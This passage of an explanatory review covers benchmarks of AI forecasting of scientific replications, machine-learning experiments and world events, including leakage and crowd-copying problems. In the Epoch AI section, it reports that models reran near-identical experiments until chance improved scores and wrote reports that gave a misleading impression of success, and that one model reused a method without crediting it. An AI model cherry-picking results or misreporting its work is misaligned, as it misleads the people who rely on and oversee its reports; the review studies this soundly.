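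The experts scored 26.5% on multiple choice, which is about what random guessing would produce. A few questions may have more than one correct option, which would make guessing less successful. Some models did no better than the experts, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21.4%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and failing all the others would give an overall score of 10% to 13%, so the experts' overall score of 20% reflects less knowledge than it seems to.

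The experts did worst in chemistry, scoring 8.8%, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts in physics but scored 26% in chemistry, and its advantage there accounts for more than four points of its five-point overall lead.

Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to questions in their own areas, and about three-quarters of the participants had doctorates. But in the published list of matches, the specialisms for quantum and atomic physics include zoology, and those for polymer chemistry include "digital technologies applied to education". Some of these people may have had other relevant training. Even so, outperforming these participants is easier than the phrase "better than experts" suggests.

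### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

Each forecaster also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was not a much better guide to their accuracy.

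Sehwag and colleagues measured whether ratings from 1 to 5 separate right answers from wrong ones. They call this calibration, but a rating on that scale isn't a probability that can be compared with a frequency. The separation matters because a forecaster who is right 20% of the time overall can still be useful if you know which answers to trust. The experts' ratings could identify such answers for only a minority of questions. If the experts were right on 80% of the questions they rated 5 and on 20% overall, those questions can't have been more than a quarter of the total.

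The models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so the outcomes were not all equally hard to predict, but the models' confidence reflected this only a little. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 2.2 out of 5 on numerical questions, where it scored 14%, and 3.8 on multiple choice, where it scored 34%. But its confidence was almost as high on free-form questions (3.7), where it scored only 18%.

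The experts may also have consulted the literature, whereas the models had no web access. In one published example, a physicist estimates a quantity from gold-ion collisions at 0.4, at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rates the question very feasible. The physicist had apparently looked up earlier results, since the explanation cites particular figures in older papers, including one on an earlier run of the same experiment. Someone who has just found a similar measurement has good reason to call the outcome predictable.

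In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident, as measured by the gap in perplexity. In the economics forecasts, models also tended to give wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately. One of those models was Claude Opus 4.6, the direct successor of a model that SciPredict tested, so a sudden jump in ability is unlikely to explain the difference. How researchers ask for confidence probably matters, and a rating from 1 to 5 may be a poor way to elicit what a model knows. For pending replications, it would be better to ask for a probability and score that.

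### Which models SciPredict can still test

Sehwag and colleagues chose papers from after March 2025 to postdate the training cutoffs of leading models, but OpenAI gives a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested. Google gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, so that model can't have read the papers in training.

The papers in the published examples run from spring to October 2025. Most of the newer models in Vivalt's study have later cutoffs than that:

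| Model | Reported cutoff | SciPredict papers that postdate it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | All |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | Those from September 2025 onwards |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | Few, if any |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Few, if any |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | None |

SciPredict is therefore still a temporal holdout for models whose training data end by March 2025, and partly for models with cutoffs later that year, but no longer for the models current in late 2026. Its questions and answers are also public on GitHub, so newer models may have trained on the benchmark itself as well as on the papers.

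Scale Labs keeps a public leaderboard for SciPredict, but a 2026 model could score much higher just by recalling the results. BrainBench has the same problem with any model trained since 2023.

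## Machine-learning experiments run for the test

A machine-learning experiment can take a few minutes on one computer, while a psychology replication takes months. Researchers can therefore run new experiments just to test a model's forecasts, which keeps the results out of its training data. These experiments test changes to programs that learn from data, which is very different from social science, but the design closely resembles a test on pending replications.

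### Choosing the better of two ideas

An earlier test relied mostly on published papers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The model had to pick the idea that did better on more benchmarks (standard performance tests). In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's reported knowledge cutoff.

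GPT-4.1 scored 52% when given summaries of related older papers. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the results of 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%.

The 52% may reflect some skill, even though it is close to what guessing would score on a single two-way choice. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the model right only if it answered correctly both times. Tossing a coin for every answer would score only 25% under this rule. For example, a model that gave consistent answers on 65% of the pairs and was right on 80% of those would score 52%.

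Papers usually present their own method as the winner, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Across 289 of these, the system averaged 81% accuracy when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser, so it may have relied on them a little.

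The researchers then recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the system was right on 29 (64%). The best experts on each topic, chosen after the answers were scored, got 27 right between them. A lead of seven pairs over the majority vote, or two over the best experts, is weak evidence that the system has better judgement than people in the field.

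The part of the study most relevant to pending replications is a small test on unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier project had implemented 35 new ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and none of this work was online. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and was right on 21 of the 33 pairs that didn't end in a tie (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't say how often the new idea won, so a rule of always picking the new idea, or always picking the existing method, might have scored just as high.

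### Running 288 new experiments

The 35 unpublished ideas took about 3,600 hours of work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) got 288 outcomes from runs of at most 15 minutes each, which is no more than 72 hours of computing in total.

The researchers used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. In one, entrants predicted taxi fares in New York, and in another, the breeds of dogs in photos. For each competition, the researchers started with a program that would have placed near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, for a total of 12 ideas per model. Each model also wrote the code for its own ideas. In one case, Fable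 5.1 added a second prediction method and averaged its output with the first, which cut the program's error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

For half of the ideas, the instructions were to make the score worse with a change that a competent researcher might still propose in good faith. This made the mix of good and bad outcomes more even.

Five models then predicted the score after each change. They received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a model produced no usable forecast, which left 269.

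Three of the five forecasters had written the code for these experiments, so the results can't have been in their training data. The results could have been in the training data of the other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, only if they had leaked before publication. The experiments had probably been run before the forecasts were made, which would mean the results already existed and were withheld from the forecasters. Even so, a leak is unlikely because there was so little time and so few people were involved. The dataset is now public, so it may be in the training data of later models.

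### How good the forecasts were

The competitions score programs on different scales, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of all the changes in that competition. They then plotted each model's predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line.

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so it runs from 0 to 1. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change rises by 1σ.

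| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Average actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

The last column follows from the published R² and slope, as explained below.

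An R² of 0.49 is already useful for choosing what to run. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, a model's top-ranked idea beats the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But even a well-calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1 on this plot. Suppose each change is the sum of a part that the forecaster can foresee and a part that it can't, and that each part is equally likely to be +1 or −1:

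| Foreseeable part | Unforeseeable part | Actual change | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

When the forecast is +1, the actual change averages +1, so the forecasts are the right size. But when the actual change is +2, the forecast is only +1, so the slope on Bansal and colleagues' plot would be 0.5.

To see whether forecasts are too large or too small, we need the line that predicts the actual change $A$ from the forecast $P$. The slopes of the two lines multiply to R²:

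$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A,P)}{\text{Var}(A)} \times \frac{\text{Cov}(A,P)}{\text{Var}(P)} = R^2$$

For Opus 5.5, the second slope is therefore 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When it predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ, so its forecasts were somewhat too large, as were those of the other four models. The models underestimated the largest changes because they couldn't predict which ideas would produce them, and making every forecast more extreme would have increased their errors. GPT-4's predictions in the survey archive were also too large, but by much more.

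The figures for direction also need a baseline. The ideas moved the score in the requested direction about 74% of the time, counting unchanged scores as worse. The forecasters didn't see those requests, but a forecaster that could recognise the deliberately bad ideas would get about 74% right without any finer judgement. Only Opus 5.5 was clearly above that level. But many of the changes were so small that their direction may have been luck, and every model did better when the researchers left out changes smaller than 0.25σ.

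Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the variation in results was unpredictable noise. *TasteVal* (2026) uses a different set of machine-learning experiments and compares models' forecasts with an estimate of how accurate a forecast could be despite such noise. It reports that models have closed half the gap between a forecast that repeats the last score and the best possible forecast.

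### New results in a familiar setting

Accuracy varied a lot between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on identifying toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a competition with a table of numbers to 0.02 on one about identifying leaves. Each competition has only about 34 ideas, so one or two large changes can strongly affect its R².

One such change came from a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the data named a giver, and the score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ. A request with a named giver has presumably succeeded, so this input nearly reveals the outcome. Opus 5.5 may have worked this out or read about it, since people discuss these competitions and publish their solutions online.

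The main weakness of the test is that models may already know related results. Nobody had run these exact changes to these programs before, but a model may well have read that distance to the airport helps to predict taxi fares. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts results on the same family of competitions, found that statistics about a competition are enough to predict many of its scores. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the model the program's current score and asking how the change will affect it.

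Despite this familiarity, the models got some predictions wrong. In the dog-breed competition, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting meant to keep a program from fitting its training examples too closely. The change was supposed to make the score worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

Three models both wrote ideas and forecast results, so the researchers also checked for self-preference. They compared how optimistic each model's forecasts were for its own ideas with how optimistic the other models' forecasts were for the same ideas, adjusting for each model's general tendencies. The average difference was 0.01σ, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. A model can therefore probably help write the questions for such a test without making overly optimistic forecasts for its own ideas.

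In a separate check, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two models' results were within 0.25σ of each other. Some of the exceptions were ideas that left important choices open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models were effectively running different experiments. A vague replication plan would likewise make the outcome depend on decisions that the forecaster can't see.

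### Predicting the rest of a training run

Training a language model can take far longer than Bansal and colleagues' small experiments, so researchers often watch the start of a run and stop it if it looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this judgement. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's progress curve, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts eight later points. The equivalent in a replication would be seeing the results from the first fifth of the participants.

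The test has 150 runs from each of three stages of training: pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Another 232 runs come from individual users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with simply repeating the last value seen. For a single run, the skill score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average error of repeating the last value}}$$

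If the last value is off by 0.20 on average and the forecast by 0.05, the skill is 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the last value scores below 0. To combine runs, the researchers take the geometric mean of their error ratios and subtract it from 1.

| Forecaster | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face users' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
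| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Repeating the last value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In pretraining and fine-tuning, the curve tracks the model's error, which usually falls smoothly. A program that sees only the curve predicts these runs nearly as well as the best language models, so high scores on them are weak evidence of judgement. Reward curves in reinforcement learning are noisier, and knowledge of the experiment helps more. Giving Opus 5 the description and code raised its skill on these curves from 0.33 to 0.43. Models that did well at one stage didn't always do well at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

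### What freezing a test set does

Zhao and colleagues froze the 450 main runs with content hashes before testing any model. A content hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Anyone who has the hashes can check that nobody altered the questions after seeing the models' answers.

Even with freezing, a model could have trained on the outcomes, because the runs were already in public logs when the researchers selected them. One comparison suggests this didn't matter much. On 129 runs that began later, and were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 0.74, and the curve-fitting program LC-PFN scored 0.64. On the main pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the two models led LC-PFN by only 0.03 to 0.04. If they had mainly been reproducing outcomes from old logs, their lead should have been smaller on the new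 runs.

The researchers created some outcomes themselves by training a small language model 72 times. In half of these runs, a change to the code stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 20% of each run, which ended before that step, so the early curves contained no sign of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower error in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the final error by 0.098, close to the actual increase of 0.116.

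However, all 36 pairs tested the same change. A model that correctly predicts the change will do harm gets every pair right, so the perfect score is closer to one successful prediction than to 36. A replication test that took many claims from one study would have the same problem.

### What improved the forecasts

When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three related runs, its error on their pretraining and fine-tuning questions fell by 39%. Letting models run code and search the literature added little. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,600 experimental records and found that adding research knowledge can improve rankings more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort.

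Extra reasoning still helped in Bansal and colleagues' test, where Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The value of related results fits the Center for Open Science's replication contest, where forecasts improved after the teams received outcomes from the same programme.

### Inventing a method instead of predicting a result

A model that predicts experiments well won't necessarily be good at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested invention directly. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It compared the models' methods with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

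On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. With similar training times, the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied its method from older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports gave a misleading impression of success. Choosing the luckiest of several results is also one reason published findings fail to replicate.

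Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but neither fully matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results.

Leakage can therefore give a model the whole answer in a forecasting test, where it only needs to remember the result. In Epoch AI's test, a model that remembered the method still had to make it work.

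Forecasters also start with an idea that someone else has chosen and specified. An inventor has to find a promising idea among a huge number of possibilities, write the code, interpret noisy results and decide what to try next. Good predictions help an inventor skip experiments that won't work, but they are no use if none of the candidate ideas is good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly warns against judging research ability from narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

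Bansal and colleagues' data suggest that a model's skill at forecasting can differ from its skill at improving programs. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra forecast about equally well, but when asked to improve a program, Fable 5.1 succeeded with 88% of its ideas and Astra with 62%. A model's failure to match SDPO is therefore little evidence that it would be bad at predicting whether SDPO works.

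## ForecastBench and live questions about world events

World events keep producing new outcomes, so a test based on them doesn't require anyone to run experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects forecasts of events that haven't happened yet and scores them as the outcomes become known. No model can have read these outcomes in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses ForecastBench questions to audit backtests for leakage.

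### How the test works

The organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with public data. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from four websites where people bet on or forecast events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

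*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. The organisers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due but give them to AI teams only 24 hours before, which leaves little time to game the test. Each dataset question asks for forecasts at several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Some market questions take years to resolve, so the organisers score forecasts on them against the website's latest crowd forecast until they do.

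In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each group's score on a question comes from its median forecast.

### Making unequal questions comparable

Models that enter at different times answer different questions, and some sets are harder than others. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how the institute has corrected for this since October 2025. For dataset questions, it fits a model of roughly this form to everyone's scores:

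$$\text{Brier}_{ij} \approx a_i + b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is forecaster $i$'s usual error and $b_j$ is the extra difficulty of question $j$. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on the spring questions and 0.16 on the summer ones. The summer questions then look 0.06 harder, so a newcomer who scores 0.15 on them gets an adjusted score of 0.09 on the spring scale.

This depends on some forecasters answering both sets of questions. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the two can be compared only through other models. As the human forecasts age, comparing new models with them requires more intermediate models.

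For market questions, the institute's main ranking measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. Dominus (2026) calculates the superforecasters' score in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026, to get 0.060.

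Since March 2026 the institute has converted these scores to a percentage, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}) \times 100\%$$

Always forecasting 0.5 gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The superforecasters' score of 0.060 converts to 75.6%. Their index on market questions had been 80.3% in April, and it fell although they made no new forecasts, because the question pool became harder on average. Index figures from different dates are therefore not comparable.

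### From a clear gap to likely parity

The gap between the best models and the superforecasters shrank over the first two years. The table gives Brier scores, and the two later rows use the difficulty adjustment.

| Date | Best AI system | Its score | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
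| March 2026 | Cassi AI's ensemble and xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.017 |

The public's median forecast scored 0.121 in 2024, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd place. Under a straight-line projection made that month, language models would match superforecasters in November 2026. The March update moved that date to between March and May 2027.

Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions, and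 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, the first time a named AI system had done so.

The institute qualified the claim, noting that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical link to them grows less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

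In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the humans had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is only partly right. Karger and colleagues say that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The company also complained that the human forecasts were old, which is a stronger objection because nobody knows how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions.

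A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. Together these results make rough parity between people and AI on this kind of question quite believable, even if ForecastBench's human baseline is too old to establish it alone.

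### Copying the crowd

A model taking a live test may be able to find other people's forecasts, even though the outcomes aren't known yet. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model that finds the market price can match the crowd without any judgement of its own. Unresolved questions are scored against the crowd's forecast, so copying it would earn a perfect provisional score.

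ForecastBench's main ranking lets models see the market price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the prices in the prompts and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the top-ranked model at the time. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price as its forecast.

Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. The difficulty adjustment for market questions already does this, because a forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would get an adjusted score of zero. Dominus therefore tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against zero. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

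Dominus describes this as scoring worse than the price the forecasters had been shown. That is slightly unfair, because the price in the prompts was ten days older than the one used for scoring and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. Still, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's, with an adjusted score of −0.022, and the superforecasters', with −0.017. Each passes a significance test when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were a comparison group from the start, but the institute had singled out Cassi because of its high score on much of the same data.

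The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, barely above the 50% for always forecasting 0.5. Most of the basic models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, but they have no search tools, so their score without it is little evidence of how a system like Cassi's would do. A separate ranking leaves prices out, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that ranking.

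### Betting everything on one event

A forecaster can also reach the top of a ranking by gambling. In Paleka and colleagues' example, it is 2023 and the 2024 US presidential election looks like an even bet. Many questions about politics in 2025 depend on who wins. An honest forecaster averages over the two results. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain, which gives a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one.

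Their paper illustrates this with biased coins, and the same numbers can describe the election. Suppose that each of many policies has a two-thirds chance of going ahead if the Republicans win and a one-third chance if the Democrats win. Before the election, the honest forecast for each policy is one half. The expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast for every policy | Republicans win | Democrats win | Average |
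|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on the Republicans) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 (bets on the Democrats) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but is never expected to come first. With 100 policies, the gambler who picked the right party beats the honest forecaster about 96% of the time. Adding more policies makes that gambler's win more certain, because the policies all depend on the same election.

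Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble like this, though the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest for people admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. Even without deliberate gambling, if hundreds of systems are biased in different directions, the top system's lead will probably come partly from a bias that happened to match how events turned out.

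They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that no single event affects every score. ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds help with this, as does its rule that a model must wait 50 days before it joins the main ranking. But 50 days is short compared with an election campaign, and forecasts made a few weeks apart can depend on the same event. The problem is worst for the superforecasters, because they made all their forecasts in a single round.

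### Which questions get asked

Finally, Paleka and colleagues object that the questions cover an odd mix of topics. In the original question bank, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflict and protests. About half of the questions from Polymarket, one of the betting sites, were about sport.

These figures overstate the imbalance in the test itself. Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each of nine sources, so the conflict database supplied about a ninth of a set, not half. But equal sampling also gave French weather about as much space as the world's conflicts, because every question from another source, DBnomics, asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on one date than on another.

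Market questions are more varied, but many are easy. Dominus found that half of them were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Good Judgment says that some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are in effect questions about a data series. It would prefer questions chosen by people who have decisions to make. The institute planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026 and to add questions that ask for a range of values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

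### World events and replications

ForecastBench provides far more outcomes than replication projects do. Some AI systems have forecast more than 3,000 market questions that have since resolved, whereas SCORE took years to replicate 274 claims. With thousands of outcomes, researchers can detect differences between forecasters that would be too small to detect with 40 replications.

Copying is less of a problem with replications, because a pending replication has no public price unless someone has organised a prediction market. A simple rule based on the original p-value can serve as the baseline instead of a market price. Correlated bets are still possible. If all the replications came from one field, an entrant could win just by guessing that most of that field's findings were false.

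The subject matter also differs. A replication forecast concerns a causal or statistical claim, and knowing the news or the recent trend in a data series won't help much in judging that claim.

Neither ForecastBench nor the Center for Open Science's contest tests the same systems on both world events and replications, so neither can show whether skill at one carries over to the other. In 2024, the models that people preferred in general conversation also tended to forecast events better (a correlation of −0.68 with the Brier score), and whatever general ability explains this could help with predicting replications too. But in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 was already close to the superforecasters on ForecastBench, all ten teams in the first round of the replication contest did worse than if they had always answered 0.5. This is only weak evidence that the skill doesn't carry over, because the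 contest's reports don't identify which teams used language models.

Models have also been weaker on questions about combinations of events. Half of the original ForecastBench questions for models asked about pairs of events, for example whether both would happen. With these included, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076, even though the researchers had to calculate the human answers to these questions by assuming the two events were independent.

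*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. A replication forecast is similar, since it asks what will happen if researchers run a particular study. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and were working on a new measurement. They were also using the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, because they could reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it made.

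Skill at forecasting some kinds of events doesn't always extend to others. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

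## How outcomes leak into dated tests, and how leaks are detected

A backtest, unlike ForecastBench, relies on dates to keep known outcomes from the model. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can fail, and each has an equivalent in tests on replications. Researchers have developed methods for detecting leaks, but all of these methods can miss a replication result that a model has learned.

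### Training cutoffs are approximate

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users how current a model's knowledge is, not to guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while later stages of training use newer data. Some developers give no date. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, lists nine recent models with no reported cutoff, including Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4.

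Paleka and colleagues give the example of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. But when they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't count this as a confirmed leak, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit, and the model could have guessed the day.

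The standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. In Anthropic's app, the instructions for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

Researchers can estimate a model's real cutoff by asking about facts from successive months and seeing when its accuracy drops. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026, and fits a curve that starts high, declines and then levels off.

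| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

If Astra's knowledge had ended on 30 April, its accuracy should have fallen to the lower level in May. It did not fall that far until June, which suggests that Astra had learned some facts from May, although a few of them may have circulated earlier. Vivalt's economics test treated papers released in May as unseen by Astra, so the test's cutoff may have been slightly too early.

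The gap for Sol is larger, but the estimate is less certain and the true month could be as early as March. SCORE's replication results came out on 1 April 2026, six weeks after Sol's stated cutoff, but the model may still have trained on them.

Measured cutoffs can also be earlier than stated ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that gpt-oss-120B's knowledge of events dropped off in September 2023, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as July 2024. Outcomes from the months in between may still have been in the training data. Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025, five months after its accuracy had reached the lower level. That level is an average over many facts, so a model can still know a particular result from the final months, especially one that attracted a lot of attention.

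It is safer to test a model on outcomes that became known after its release date than on those that became known after its training cutoff. Most developers don't change a model's weights after release, and unchanged weights can't contain an outcome that became known later. But using the release date leaves fewer outcomes to test, and none for a model that has just been released.

### Searches that return later information

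If a model can search the web during a backtest, the tester usually limits the search to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, and had a language model grade each page for information from after the forecast date. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures are approximate because the grader agreed with human labels on only 76% of 134 sampled pages.

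El Lahib and colleagues found four kinds of leak:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** An article from 2016 had a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of relations between the US and Iran up to 2025 didn't mention a war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

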